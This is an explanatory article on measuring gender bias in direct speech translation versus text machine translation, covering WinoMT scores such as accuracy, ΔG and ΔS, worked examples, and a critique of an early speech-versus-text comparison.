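# Gender bias in end-to-end speech translation compared with text machine translation, and how translation quality affects the measurement

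## How speech and text systems come to choose a gender

Speech translation turns speech in one language into written text in another. Like text translation, it often requires choosing a gender that the original sentence doesn't specify. English has few gendered words, while French, Italian, Spanish and many other languages mark gender on nouns, adjectives, articles and some verb forms. A system translating from English into one of these languages therefore has to choose between masculine and feminine forms, and it can choose the wrong one. Researchers call it gender bias when these errors are uneven, for example when a system uses masculine forms for women more often than feminine forms for men, or always translates nurses as women.

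### A choice that English leaves open

"I am a good teacher" has two French translations, with *un bon enseignant* for a man and *une bonne enseignante* for a woman. The article, the adjective and the noun all change. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes this as a grammatical constraint that one language has and the other lacks. English marks gender in *he* and *she*, in words such as *boy* and *girl*, and in a few pairs like *actor* and *actress*, but the pronoun *I* does not indicate the speaker's gender.

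Sometimes a word in the sentence, called a content cue, fixes the gender of the person mentioned. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design," *she* refers to the developer, so a Spanish translation needs the feminine form of "developer." Nouns like *mom* and first names like *Paul* can also be content cues. To use the cue in this example, the system has to connect *she* with the right one of two people. The sentence comes from WinoST, a set of 3,888 recorded English sentences that Costa-jussà, Basta and Gállego (2020), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Speech Translation*, built to test speech systems. One woman recorded all of them, so her voice doesn't help a system determine the developer's gender.

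Other sentences have no content cue. "I was born and brought up in Mumbai" becomes *Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai* in Italian if a woman says it and *Sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai* if a man does. The example is from MuST-SHE, a test set that Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues (2020), in *Gender in Danger?*, drew from TED talk recordings. The only evidence of gender in such a recording is the speaker's voice, chiefly its pitch, and this voice cue can mislead. Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues (2020) note in *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* that it may serve children, transgender people and people with vocal impairments badly. They labelled the speakers of more than 2,000 TED talks by the pronouns in each speaker's published profile and ignored the sound of the voice.

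A voice cue is also irrelevant when the speaker is talking about somebody else. In another MuST-SHE recording, a man describes a woman meeting "two of her dearest friends, these older women". The Italian word for "friends" must be feminine here (*amiche*), whatever the pitch of his voice.

Often neither kind of cue is present. Nothing in "The doctor spoke to the responsible nurse in the hospital" gives either person's gender, yet Costa-jussà and colleagues expect a typical system to write a male doctor and a female nurse in Spanish. Without a cue, a system uses whatever was most common in the text it learned from. Jurafsky and Martin report that systems often use male forms by default, known as the masculine default, and that they also follow stereotypes. Translating from Hungarian, whose pronoun *ő* means both *he* and *she*, one system produced "she is a nurse" and "he is a CEO". Gaido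 and colleagues attribute the masculine default to training data in which female speakers and feminine forms are rarer. In the English–Italian part of MuST-C, a collection of translated TED talks used in much of this research, they counted 316 hours of speech by men and 136 by women, about 30% of the total.

### What each kind of system has to go on

Text machine translation starts from written words. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the source sentence into a set of numbers, *h*, that represents the words in their context. A second part, the decoder, then writes the translation one word (or fragment of a word) at a time, and each new word depends on the source and on everything the decoder has already written:

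*y*ₜ₊₁ = decoder(*h*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ)

When a decoder has produced *Je suis* and must choose between *un* and *une*, it will tend to follow the more frequent pattern in its training data if the source gives no cue. After *un*, French agreement makes *bon* and *enseignant* much likelier than their feminine counterparts, so the choice of article can determine the gender of all three words. Agreement sometimes fails, though. Given an English sentence that refers to an injured construction worker as *she*, the speech system that Costa-jussà and colleagues tested wrote the masculine *trabajador* and, later in the same Spanish sentence, the feminine *herida* for "injured". The system had evidently made some use of the pronoun but had not applied it to the noun.

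A cascade puts a speech recogniser in front of a text translation system. The recogniser converts the audio into an English transcript, and the translation system works from that transcript alone. Sperber and Paulik (2020), in *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise*, write the arrangement as a formula. With *X* for the audio, *S* for a transcript and *T* for a translation, a cascade approximates the probability of a translation as

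P(*T* | *X*) ≈ Σ P(*T* | *S*) · P(*S* | *X*)

where the sum runs over all possible transcripts. There are far too many of these to consider, so the basic cascade keeps only the recogniser's best guess. If that guess has *he* where the speaker said *she*, the content cue now points the wrong way, and the translation component has no access to the audio that could correct it. Researchers call this error propagation. The formula also shows a loss that occurs even when recognition is flawless. The translation depends on *S* and not on *X*, so anything missing from the transcript is missing from the translation step, and a transcript of "I was born and brought up in Mumbai" is the same whoever said it. A cascade with a perfect recogniser has exactly the information that a text system has. With a real recogniser it has somewhat less, unless somebody adds to it: Bentivogli and colleagues built one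 version of their cascade in which a tag before each transcript gave the speaker's gender.

In direct speech translation, a single encoder–decoder turns audio into translated text without a transcript. In the system of Costa-jussà and colleagues, software slides a short window along the recording in steps of 10 milliseconds and records the sound's energy in different frequency bands as 40 numbers per step. The first layers of the network shorten this sequence by a factor of four, so five seconds of speech reach the later layers as about 125 sets of numbers. The decoder then works much as it does in text translation. The audio in principle contains both kinds of cue, the pronoun and the pitch of the voice, though only experiments can show whether a given model uses the voice. The pronoun is harder to identify than in text translation. A text system receives *she* as a written word, but a direct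 system has to recover it from a fraction of a second of audio while also learning to translate.

A newer design, the SpeechLLM, attaches an audio encoder to a large language model originally built for text. An adapter converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process. *The Effectiveness of Speech Modality Integration into LLMs* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these models from older direct systems because they retain what the language model learned from text. Like a direct system, a SpeechLLM receives the audio and not only a transcript.

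### Word error rate, BLEU and F1

Word error rate measures the accuracy of speech recognition. It is the number of words that a recogniser substituted, inserted or left out, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. The sentence about the developer and the designer has 13 words, so a recogniser that writes *he* for *she* and gets everything else right has an error rate of 1/13, or 7.7%. Writing *a* for *the* would give the same rate, although only the first error removes the evidence about gender. The textbook's chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* gives a much worse example, a telephone utterance, also of 13 words, with six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, which is a rate of 76.9%. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions count. The recogniser that Costa-jussà and colleagues evaluated on TED talks had a rate of about 24%, or roughly one error for every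 four words.

Most research on gender in speech translation measures translation quality with BLEU. This score is based on the proportions of single words and of two-, three- and four-word sequences in a system's output that also occur in a human translation. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four proportions and applies a penalty if the output is too short. Suppose the speaker is a woman, the human translation is *Je suis née et j'ai grandi à Mumbai*, and the system writes the masculine *né* instead of the feminine *née*. Counting *j'ai* as one word, 7 of 8 single words match, as do 5 of 7 two-word sequences, 3 of 6 three-word sequences and 2 of 5 four-word sequences. The geometric mean is 0.59, which researchers would usually write as 59 out of 100, so one missing letter lowers the score by 41 points. The system would also score 59 if it wrote *Je suis mort et j'ai grandi à Mumbai*,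 which says that the speaker is dead.

BLEU treats a wrong gender as just another mismatched word. Researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, so gender barely affects the score. Even in MuST-SHE, where every segment contains at least one gender-marked word, such words make up only about 2,000 of 30,000. A difference in BLEU between two systems therefore mostly reflects other things, which makes it usable as a gauge of general quality, though only a rough one. Jurafsky and Martin warn that scores based on overlap do poorly at comparing different translation architectures and are best kept for tracking changes to a single system. Their warning applies to comparisons between speech and text systems.

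F1 suits the gender question better, because researchers can compute it separately for men and women. It combines precision (of the forms the system wrote as masculine, how many should have been?) with recall (of the people who should have been masculine, how many came out that way?). The formula is 2PR/(P + R), which stays close to the lower of the two. Imagine 20 sentences, half about men and half about women, and a system that writes masculine forms for nine of the men and five of the women, and feminine forms for everyone else:

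| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 9/14 = 64% | 9/10 = 90% | 75% |
| Feminine | 5/6 = 83% | 5/10 = 50% | 62.5% |

A system that translated every person as masculine would have a feminine F1 of zero but would still get a masculine F1 of 67%, with 100% recall and 50% precision.

### Why direct systems had so little to learn from

Around 2020, text translation systems had a large advantage over direct speech translation systems, mainly because they had more training data. A text system learns from sentences paired with their translations, which institutions produce as part of their ordinary work. The United Nations corpus alone has on the order of 10 million sentences across six languages, and film subtitles supply more. A direct system needs recordings matched sentence by sentence to translations, and hardly anyone produces those for other purposes. Sperber and Paulik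 describe one early project that had people translate an existing collection of transcribed speech by hand. This was too expensive to do on a large scale, so later researchers gathered what they could from the web.

Bentivogli and colleagues trained the translation half of their cascade on 70 million sentence pairs for Italian and 120 million for French. For their direct system, MuST-C, then the largest free collection of translated speech, supplied about 250,000 pairs per language, which is 280 times fewer for Italian and 480 times fewer for French. To make up some of the shortfall, they also trained the direct system on audiobook recordings, with translations that their own text system had produced from the transcripts. This common practice may have affected gender, since a direct system that learns from such translations can pick up the text system's masculine default. Audiobooks are also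 poor material for learning any link between voice and grammar because, as Gaido and colleagues note of the same recordings, the *I* in the text does not refer to the person reading it aloud.

The shortage of training data hurt the translation quality of direct systems. *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation* (2019) compared a direct model with a cascade built from matching components, and the direct model did better only when both had the full training set. By 2019 the gap between the two approaches had narrowed to under 2 BLEU points in the field's main evaluation campaign, and direct systems kept improving steadily, according to *How "Real" is Your Real-Time Simultaneous Speech-to-Text Translation System?* (2024). But in a broad 2025 comparison by Papi and colleagues, cascades were still the most reliable choice overall, although the newest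 SpeechLLMs matched or beat them in a number of settings.

A speech system that gets more genders wrong than a text system may be more biased, or it may only be worse at translating. In 2020 Costa-jussà and colleagues found that their direct system gave people the right gender less often than commercial text systems did, and explained that "lower system performance implies higher biases". Bentivogli and colleagues reasoned similarly when their direct system did worst on feminine forms with a content cue, calling it "intrinsically weaker" because it had been trained on much less data. But a system that fails to translate *developer* as feminine may do so because it favours masculine forms for developers even when the sentence says *she*, or because it missed the pronoun in the audio or replaced *developer* with an unrelated word. If the last two errors are equally common for men and women,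 they reflect poor translation rather than gender bias.

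## What the standard gender scores count

Costa-jussà and colleagues scored their speech system by the rules of WinoMT, a test of written translation. WinoST is a recording of WinoMT's 3,888 English sentences. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, created WinoMT by combining two existing collections, Winogender (720 sentences) and WinoBias (3,168), which were written to test whether software can tell whom a pronoun refers to. Each sentence has a pronoun that refers to one of two people, who are usually named by occupation. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation," *her* means the doctor.

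### The WinoMT test

The answer key gives the gender of the person the pronoun refers to, which is male in 1,826 sentences, female in 1,822 and neutral in 240. (The figures for the two collections in the paper's table add up to 1,822 male and 1,826 female, but four sentences make almost no difference to any score.) The other person's gender isn't scored, so translating the nurse as a man or a woman makes no difference.

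Each WinoBias sentence is also labelled stereotypical or anti-stereotypical. In half of them (1,584), the person's gender is the majority in their occupation according to US labour statistics, and in the other 1,584 it is the minority. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The chief gave the housekeeper a tip because she was helpful." This sentence is stereotypical because about 88% of American housekeepers are women. With *he* in place of *she*, it is anti-stereotypical.

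To test a system, researchers have it translate all the sentences, then score the translations with software. An alignment program matches English words to words in the translation, such as *the doctor* to *el doctor*, using correspondences it learns from the system's own output. A grammar analyser for the target language then determines the noun's gender, and a script compares it with the key. For the sentence about the operation, *la doctora* is right and *el doctor* is wrong.

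The test scores only the gender of the noun. The Spanish sentence with a masculine *trabajador* therefore counts as an error even though *herida* is feminine, and a translation that gets the noun right counts as a success even if the rest is garbled. The test doesn't need human translations for comparison, which makes it easy to extend to new languages. But without them, as Saunders and Byrne (2020) point out in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, researchers can't compute BLEU on these sentences, so they have to measure translation quality on other text.

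The alignment program and the grammar analyser both make mistakes. To estimate how often, Stanovsky and colleagues sampled 100 translations for each system and language and had two native speakers mark the gender of the noun, which gave 9,600 judgments. The software agreed with the annotators 87% of the time on average. The annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time, and some of their disagreements arose because the translations were incoherent.

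If the remaining 13% were random mix-ups of masculine and feminine, a true accuracy of *a* would be measured as 0.87*a* + 0.13(1 − *a*), or 0.13 + 0.74*a*. Any difference in accuracy between two groups would shrink by about a quarter, so a true gap of 20 points would be measured as about 15. In practice, many of the mistakes come from particular words. The French and Italian article *l'* can be masculine or feminine, and the Hebrew words for a male and a female baker are spelled the same. Stanovsky and colleagues also list words with no feminine form, such as *soldat* ("soldier") in French.

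Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky (2020), in *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020*, later added Czech and Polish to the test, with lists of the possible forms of each occupation. Their software matched human judgments in 96% of Czech cases and 99% of Polish ones. They dropped 470 sentences from the Czech version, including all the neutral ones and those about guests and movers, for which Czech has no feminine noun. Scores in different languages therefore don't come from exactly the same test.

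### Overall gender accuracy, ΔG and ΔS

Researchers usually report three numbers from WinoMT:

overall gender accuracy = sentences with the correct gender / all sentences

ΔG = F1(masculine) − F1(feminine)

ΔS = score(stereotypical) − score(anti-stereotypical)

Overall gender accuracy counts a noun as wrong if the scoring software can't determine its gender. In Italian, which has no neuter, it also seems to count the 240 neutral sentences as wrong whatever the system writes. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) reports overall, masculine and feminine accuracies for three language models translating into Italian, and the figures are consistent only if practically all the neutral sentences are counted as errors. A flawless translator would then score 93.8%, and one that got half the men and half the women right would score about 47%.

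ΔG, the gender gap, is zero when a system makes equally many errors on men and women, and positive when it does better on men. Because it uses F1, it can be much smaller than the difference in error rates. The system in the previous section's 20-sentence example got 90% of the men and 50% of the women right, a difference of 40 points. Its F1 scores were 75 for men and 62.5 for women, so its ΔG is only 12.5. Each time the system translates a woman with a masculine form, it lowers the precision of its masculine forms, so the masculine score falls along with the feminine one.

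Some papers define the gap differently, so readers need to check the formula before comparing results. *Target-Agnostic Gender-Aware Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Bias in Multilingual Machine Translation* (2023) subtracts accuracies, which would give a gap of 40 for the same 20 sentences. Papi and colleagues use the official scoring script but divide the F1 difference by the masculine score, which gives a relative gap of 16.7%.

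Definitions of ΔS, the stereotype gap, also vary. Stanovsky and colleagues computed it from F1, whereas Saunders and Byrne used accuracy. Kocmi and colleagues describe it as a difference in F1 in their text, but as a difference in accuracy in the caption of their results table. Definitions may vary partly because the scoring script doesn't calculate ΔS in a single step. Users run the script separately on the full set, the stereotypical sentences and the anti-stereotypical ones, according to the instructions in the *mt_gender* repository on GitHub.

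The choice between accuracy and F1 matters less for ΔS than for ΔG. Suppose a system gets all the men and 60% of the women right in stereotypical sentences, and 80% of the men and 20% of the women right in anti-stereotypical ones. ΔS is 80 − 50 = 30 when calculated from accuracy, and about 34 when calculated from F1 averaged over the two genders.

### Three imaginary translators

Three simple translators that ignore the pronoun show what these scores can and can't detect. The first always uses masculine forms. The second chooses masculine or feminine forms for each person at random, with equal probability. The third follows occupational stereotypes, translating every housekeeper as a woman and every mechanic as a man.

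We can give each of them the 3,168 sentences that have a stereotype label and assume for simplicity that men and women are equal in number. The sentences then contain 792 men and 792 women in stereotypical occupations, and the same numbers in anti-stereotypical ones.

The always-masculine translator gives the correct gender for all 1,584 men and the wrong one for all 1,584 women. Like the all-masculine system in the previous section, it has a masculine F1 of 66.7 and a feminine F1 of zero. It gets the gender right in half of the stereotypical sentences and half of the anti-stereotypical ones, so ΔS is also zero.

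The system that picks gender by coin toss gets about 396 people right in each group of 792. Its precision and recall are 50% for both genders, so there is no gap of either kind.

The stereotype-follower gets all 1,584 stereotypical sentences right and all the others wrong, which gives it the largest possible ΔS. Its ΔG is still zero, because its precision and recall are 50% for both genders. It writes masculine forms for 792 men and 792 women, and feminine forms for the other 792 women and 792 men.

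| Translator | Overall gender accuracy | Masculine F1 | Feminine F1 | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 50% | 66.7 | 0 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Stereotypes only | 50% | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

Systems that behave very differently can all have an overall gender accuracy of 50%, a level that many commercial systems of 2019 hardly exceeded. The gaps can also mislead, because a system that picks gender by coin toss scores perfectly on both, although it misgenders half of all people.

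Saunders and Byrne warn that ΔS is small for any system that uses masculine forms for nearly everyone. One of the Polish systems that Kocmi and colleagues tested comes close to this, with an accuracy of 46.1% and a ΔS of only 4.3, but a ΔG of 50.3. Saunders and Byrne therefore also report the ratio of masculine to feminine forms in a system's output, which should be close to 1 on a balanced test.

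Real systems use pronouns some of the time, and how often they do so affects ΔG even if their default gender is the same. Suppose two translators both write masculine forms whenever they miss the pronoun, but one catches it in 80% of sentences and the other in 50%. Both get all the men right. The first gets 80% of the women right, which gives it an accuracy of 90% and a ΔG of 2. The second gets 50% of the women right, which gives it an accuracy of 75% and a ΔG of 13. A direct speech system that has trouble recognizing *she* could therefore have a larger ΔG than a text system with the same masculine default.

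Manna and colleagues proposed a stricter score in 2025, minimal pair accuracy, which shows whether a system responds to the pronoun at all. They take two sentences that are identical except for *he* and *she*, and give credit only if the system gets both right. The always-masculine translator and the stereotype-follower would score zero. The coin-tosser would score 25%, since it has a one-in-two chance on each sentence, and that is the most any translator that ignores the pronoun can expect. Three established text translation models scored 6%, 30% and 38% in Italian. Manna and colleagues later found that Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, scored only 13% although its overall gender accuracy was 49%, so most of its correct answers evidently didn't depend on the pronoun.

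The same 2026 paper measures the masculine default directly. The researchers replaced the pronouns in WinoMT with *they* and adjusted the grammar to remove every content cue, then counted how often each model chose a masculine form. Llama 2 did so in 85% of the cases where the software could recognise a gender. TowerInstruct, a version of Llama 2 further trained on translation and on following instructions, did so in 75%. Since no answer is wrong in these sentences, the result doesn't depend on how well a model finds pronouns.

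A system can give a noun the wrong gender even when it is able to produce the right form. Google Translate turned "The janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen" into Spanish with a masculine baker, *el panadero*, and the feminine pronoun *ella*. When Stanovsky and colleagues changed "the baker" to "the pretty baker", the system produced *la panadera bonita*. Adding "pretty" to the women and "handsome" to the men throughout the test raised its Spanish accuracy by 10 points. In these cases, the system had made too little use of the pronoun and needed a stereotyped adjective to choose the right form.

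### How many people a system misgenders, and whether it favours one gender

Overall gender accuracy measures how often a system gets people's gender right, while ΔG measures whether it misgenders one gender more than the other. Suppose one system gets 90% of men and 70% of women right, and another gets 55% of each. The first favours men and the second favours neither gender, but women are still better off with the first, which misgenders 30% of them instead of 45%.

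The total number of errors and the gap between men and women can change together. Llama 2 got 81% of the men and 23% of the women right, while TowerInstruct got 73% of the men and 52% of the women right. TowerInstruct therefore misgendered fewer people overall and had a much smaller gap, but it misgendered more men. *Watching the Watchers* (2024), which examines gender bias in programs that grade translations, separates the two measures by plotting the total error rate against the distance from equal treatment, and a good program has to do well on both.

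Lower overall gender accuracy in a speech system therefore doesn't show that it favours men more than a text system does. To show that, researchers need to know the gaps and how much of each comes from missed pronouns and other translation failures.

### What a wrong gender costs the user

*What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much work it takes to correct gender in machine translations. In the study, 88 people (74 professional translators and 14 high-school students) corrected Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. They edited lightly and made sure the text referred to the person as a woman or as a man, depending on their instructions. Each translation was corrected twice, once for each gender, by different people. Since the starting text was identical, the difference in effort comes from gender and not from the general difficulty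 of the sentence.

On average, 250 sentences took 2 hours 27 minutes to correct for a woman and 1 hour 8 minutes for a man, a difference of about 19 seconds per sentence. Participants had to change 221 of the 250 sentences for a woman and only 64 for a man. The professional translators' results for Italian show how much the source text mattered:

| English source (250 sentences each) | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Sentences changed, feminine | Sentences changed, masculine |
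|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia biographies with a content cue | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 142 | 83 |
| Wikipedia biographies without a cue | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 243 | 70 |
| TED speakers referring to themselves, without a cue | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 226 | 58 |

Content cues reduced the difference considerably but did not remove it. In the other two sets, no text system could have determined which form to use, but most of the errors still affected women because Google Translate usually chose the masculine form.

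The researchers also estimated the difference in cost. For an average Italian set of 5,629 words, a customer whose translator charged by the amount of editing would pay about €203 for the feminine version and €177 for the masculine one, or 14% more. If the translator charged by the word, both would cost €177, and the translator would do the extra editing unpaid.

The study didn't examine why Google Translate produced each wrong form, and the reason makes little difference to the work of correcting it. A woman whose biography describes her as a man has to correct it whether the system ignored a pronoun, never received one or defaulted to the masculine. A speech system that misgenders more people because it translates less well creates more of this work, even if it misgenders men and women equally often.

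The size of the effect depends on the setting. Every sentence in the study required a choice of gender, which is realistic for biographies and CVs but not for most texts. The researchers also tested only one translation system. They expect the burden to be greater for people who know the languages less well and may not notice the errors.

Differences in BLEU were a poor guide to differences in editing effort. For each sentence, Savoldi and colleagues compared the difference in effort with the difference in BLEU between scoring the output against a feminine reference translation and against a masculine one. The correlation was only −0.19 for the amount of editing and −0.18 for time. The correlations are negative because higher BLEU means a closer match to the reference and therefore less editing. The comparison didn't include WinoMT scores, so it doesn't show how well ΔG would predict effort.

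In *OUVIA*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026) asked 174 English speakers whether they would rely on automatic Portuguese translations of their own recorded speech. They found only about half of the translations usable. Their ratings correlated more strongly with the share of comprehension questions that a Portuguese reader could answer from the translation (0.63) than with standard automatic quality scores (0.42 to 0.49). The study covered usability in general and didn't count misgendering, but among speakers whose first language was Hindi, women rated their translations as less usable than men rated theirs, although bilingual judges had given the women's translations higher marks for quality.

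## The first comparison of a speech system with text systems

Costa-jussà and colleagues released the spoken version of WinoMT in October 2020, a year after Stanovsky and colleagues' scores for text systems on the same sentences became available. Stanovsky and colleagues had tested four commercial services (Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, Amazon Translate and SYSTRAN) and two academic models. Costa-jussà and colleagues trained one direct speech system, scored its translations by the same method, and compared the results with those of the commercial services. The speech system had lower overall gender accuracy in all four languages tested (German, Spanish, French and Italian), but its gender gap and stereotype gap were often smaller. The comparison varies considerably depending on the text system.

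### The recordings and the speech system

The *WinoST* dataset (2020) consists of a text file and recordings of one American woman reading the WinoMT sentences. Researchers still use it, including Papi and colleagues in their 2025 comparison. Her voice does not indicate the gender of the people in the sentences, but it may have influenced the system's choices.

The speech system was an S-Transformer, an audio version of the Transformer network design widely used in text translation. A Transformer represents each position in a sequence by drawing on all the other positions, giving each a computed weight. This is harder with audio than with text, because a spoken sentence consists of hundreds of very short steps and neighbouring steps sound almost alike. In their conference slides, Costa-jussà and colleagues list three changes that deal with this. The first layers combine neighbouring time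 steps and frequency bands. Later layers relate different parts of the recording across both time and frequency. A penalty that grows with the logarithm of the distance between two steps makes the network favour nearby sounds, though it can still use distant ones. The researchers also trained the encoder on speech recognition before training the whole model to translate.

All the training data came from MuST-C, a collection that Di Gangi, Cattoni and colleagues built from TED talks (*MuST-C*, 2019). They split the transcripts and translations into sentences, paired them up, and used software to find each English sentence in the audio. They discarded any talk in which the software missed 15% or more of the words. The result was 408 hours of translated speech for German, 465 for Italian, 492 for French and 504 for Spanish.

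The trained system scored 17.8 BLEU in German, 18.3 in Italian, 21.9 in Spanish and 28.2 in French. These scores are 3 to 6 points higher than those of the speech systems that Di Gangi and colleagues had published with the collection a year earlier, so the system was reasonable for its time. It still made many mistakes, including some that WinoMT does not measure. For "The nurse sent the carpenter to the hospital because he was extremely cautious," it produced the correct masculine *el enfermero* in Spanish but translated "cautious" as *consciente* ("aware").

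As with the injured construction worker, the system sometimes applied a pronoun's gender to only part of a sentence. In a Spanish translation about a male nurse, it wrote the feminine *la enfermera* and then *él era el mejor* ("he was the best"). In French, it called a female farmer *l'agriculteur*, which is masculine, but kept the pronoun *elle*. In "The writer wrote a book about the carpenter because her story is very moving," the French pronoun can't show the carpenter's gender, because *son histoire* means both "his story" and "her story". Only the noun can show that the carpenter is a woman, and the system wrote the masculine *le charpentier*.

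Costa-jussà and colleagues also report that the system always translated "nurse" as feminine in Spanish and Italian, and "developer" as masculine in Italian and French. The claim about Spanish can't be quite right, because their own examples include the masculine *el enfermero*.

### Accuracy and gaps beside the most accurate text systems

The table compares the speech system with the commercial text system that had the highest overall gender accuracy in each language: Microsoft for German, Amazon for Spanish and Italian, and Google for French.

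| | Accuracy, speech | Accuracy, text | ΔG, speech | ΔG, text | ΔS, speech | ΔS, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 51.0% | 74.1% | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 30.2 |
| Spanish | 45.2% | 59.4% | 25.7 | 15.4 | 12.3 | 22.3 |
| French | 43.2% | 63.6% | 13.7 | 6.4 | 14.5 | 26.7 |
| Italian | 37.3% | 42.4% | 23.6 | 27.8 | 5.6 | 18.5 |

The speech system's accuracy was 23.1 points lower in German, 20.4 in French, 14.2 in Spanish and 5.1 in Italian. Its gender gap was smaller in Italian but larger in French, Spanish and German, though the difference in German was less than 2 points. Its stereotype gap was 10 to 29 points smaller in every language. None of these gaps is negative, so a smaller number means more equal scores. Saunders and Byrne point out that large negative gaps are as undesirable as large positive ones.

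Whether the speech system was more biased than the text systems depends on how bias is defined. The speech system was clearly worse at getting people's gender right, but the most accurate text systems followed occupational stereotypes more. For the difference between men and women, the result depends on the language.

Costa-jussà and colleagues wrote that the "big gap" in accuracy is smaller for ΔG and ΔS, and that the speech system did better than text on ΔG in Italian and on ΔS in German and Italian. Their list should also have included ΔS in Spanish, where the speech system's value was 12.3 and the four commercial systems' values were between 15.0 and 23.2.

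A slip in the paper may explain the omission. Its results table gives the Spanish ΔS as 12.3, but the discussion gives it as 25.7, which is the Spanish ΔG. The discussion describes this number as a sign of bias towards male translations, which is what ΔG measures, so the wrong symbol was probably written. A ΔS of 25.7 would mean that the speech system followed stereotypes in Spanish more than any of the commercial systems did, but the correct value is lower than all of theirs.

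### Comparison figures from different text systems

For German and Italian, the paper compares the speech system with different text systems on different metrics. The German text accuracy of 74.1% comes from Microsoft, but the ΔS of 12.5 comes from Google. Microsoft's ΔS was 30.2. The Italian text accuracy and ΔG come from Amazon, but the ΔS of 9.4 comes from SYSTRAN. Amazon's ΔS was 18.5.

The paper seems to use the best text result for each score, although for German ΔS it misses SYSTRAN's 10.3. This is a fair test of whether a speech system has caught up with the best available result on each measure, but a weaker test of whether one kind of system is more biased than the other. No text system tested in 2019 combined a German accuracy of 74.1% with a ΔS of 12.5. Mixing results from different systems also makes the speech system look worse than it would against a single text system. Its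 advantage on ΔS is 11 points in German and 4 in Italian with the paper's figures, but 29 and 13 if the accuracy and ΔS come from the same text system.

Comparing the speech system with the most accurate of four text systems also makes the difference in accuracy larger. Across the four languages, the difference averages 15.7 points against the best commercial system, but only 7.0 against the average of all four text systems. Costa-jussà and colleagues had only one speech system, so they could not choose the best of several for speech.

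### Why the speech system had a smaller stereotype gap

A system can reduce ΔS by getting more female mechanics and male housekeepers right, or by getting more male mechanics and female housekeepers wrong. The published numbers are enough to estimate which happened.

Stanovsky and colleagues published Google Translate's accuracy on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences separately. It was 80% and 54% in French, 67% and 46% in Spanish, 69% and 57% in German, and 52% and 30% in Italian. In each language, the difference is within a point of the ΔS published for Google Translate, so the disagreement over whether ΔS comes from F1 or from accuracy hardly matters for these results.

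For the other systems, the accuracies on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences have to be calculated from overall gender accuracy and ΔS. The calculation assumes that the 240 sentences with a neutral pronoun count as errors, which leaves 3,648 of the 3,888, and that a system does about equally well on sentences with and without a stereotype label. For the speech system in Spanish, an accuracy of 45.2% on all sentences becomes 48.2% on the 3,648. A ΔS of 12.3 then puts accuracy about 6 points higher on stereotypical sentences and about 6 points lower on anti-stereotypical ones, at 54% and 42%. Rescaling Google's overall accuracies in the same way gives the average of its two published figures to within about a point in all four languages.

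The next table shows the results, with the same text systems as before. Stanovsky and colleagues published the French text figures, and the rest are estimates.

| | Stereotypical, speech | Stereotypical, text | Anti-stereotypical, speech | Anti-stereotypical, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 55% | 94% | 54% | 64% |
| Spanish | 54% | 74% | 42% | 52% |
| French | 53% | 80% | 39% | 54% |
| Italian | 43% | 54% | 37% | 36% |

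The stereotype gap was smaller for speech because the speech system did much worse on the stereotypical sentences, where the text systems were ahead by 11 to 39 points. On sentences about people in occupations that are unusual for their gender, the text system was ahead by 10 to 15 points in German, Spanish and French, and the two systems were about level in Italian.

This weakens any claim that the speech system was less prone to stereotypes. A text system gets some stereotypical sentences right by finding the pronoun and others by guessing gender from the occupation, and those guesses are wrong when the sentence contradicts the stereotype. A speech system that learned the same associations less well, or often failed to produce the occupation at all, would benefit less from guessing on stereotypical sentences and make fewer of these errors on the others.

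Costa-jussà and colleagues single out German as the language with the highest accuracy and the smallest gaps. Without the neutral sentences, the speech system's accuracy was about 54%, with a ΔG of 1.7 and a ΔS of 1.5, while the imaginary coin-toss translator scores 50%, 0 and 0. We can't tell from these three scores whether the speech system was close to guessing, or whether it used the pronoun fairly well but left out or garbled the occupation in many sentences. Its accuracy would also have been about 54% if it had produced no recognisable gender for a third of the people, equally often for men and women, and got 82% of the others right.

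### Text systems that were no more accurate

Microsoft's German system was exceptional; the other commercial systems had accuracies between 48.6% and 62.4% in German, and SYSTRAN's was lower than the speech system's. The two academic models were also close to the speech system in at least one language. One, by Ott and colleagues, had recently achieved the best English–French result on a standard 2014 test set. The other, by Edunov and colleagues, had won the English–German competition at the field's main evaluation campaign in 2018. Costa-jussà and colleagues left both out of their comparison.

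| Language | System | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Speech | 51.0% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| | SYSTRAN | 48.6% | 34.5 | 10.3 |
| | Edunov and colleagues | 52.5% | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Spanish | Speech | 45.2% | 25.7 | 12.3 |
| | SYSTRAN | 45.6% | 46.3 | 15.0 |
| French | Speech | 43.2% | 13.7 | 14.5 |
| | SYSTRAN | 45.0% | 44.0 | 9.4 |
| | Ott and colleagues | 49.4% | 2.6 | 16.1 |
| Italian | Speech | 37.3% | 23.6 | 5.6 |
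| | SYSTRAN | 38.9% | 47.5 | 9.4 |

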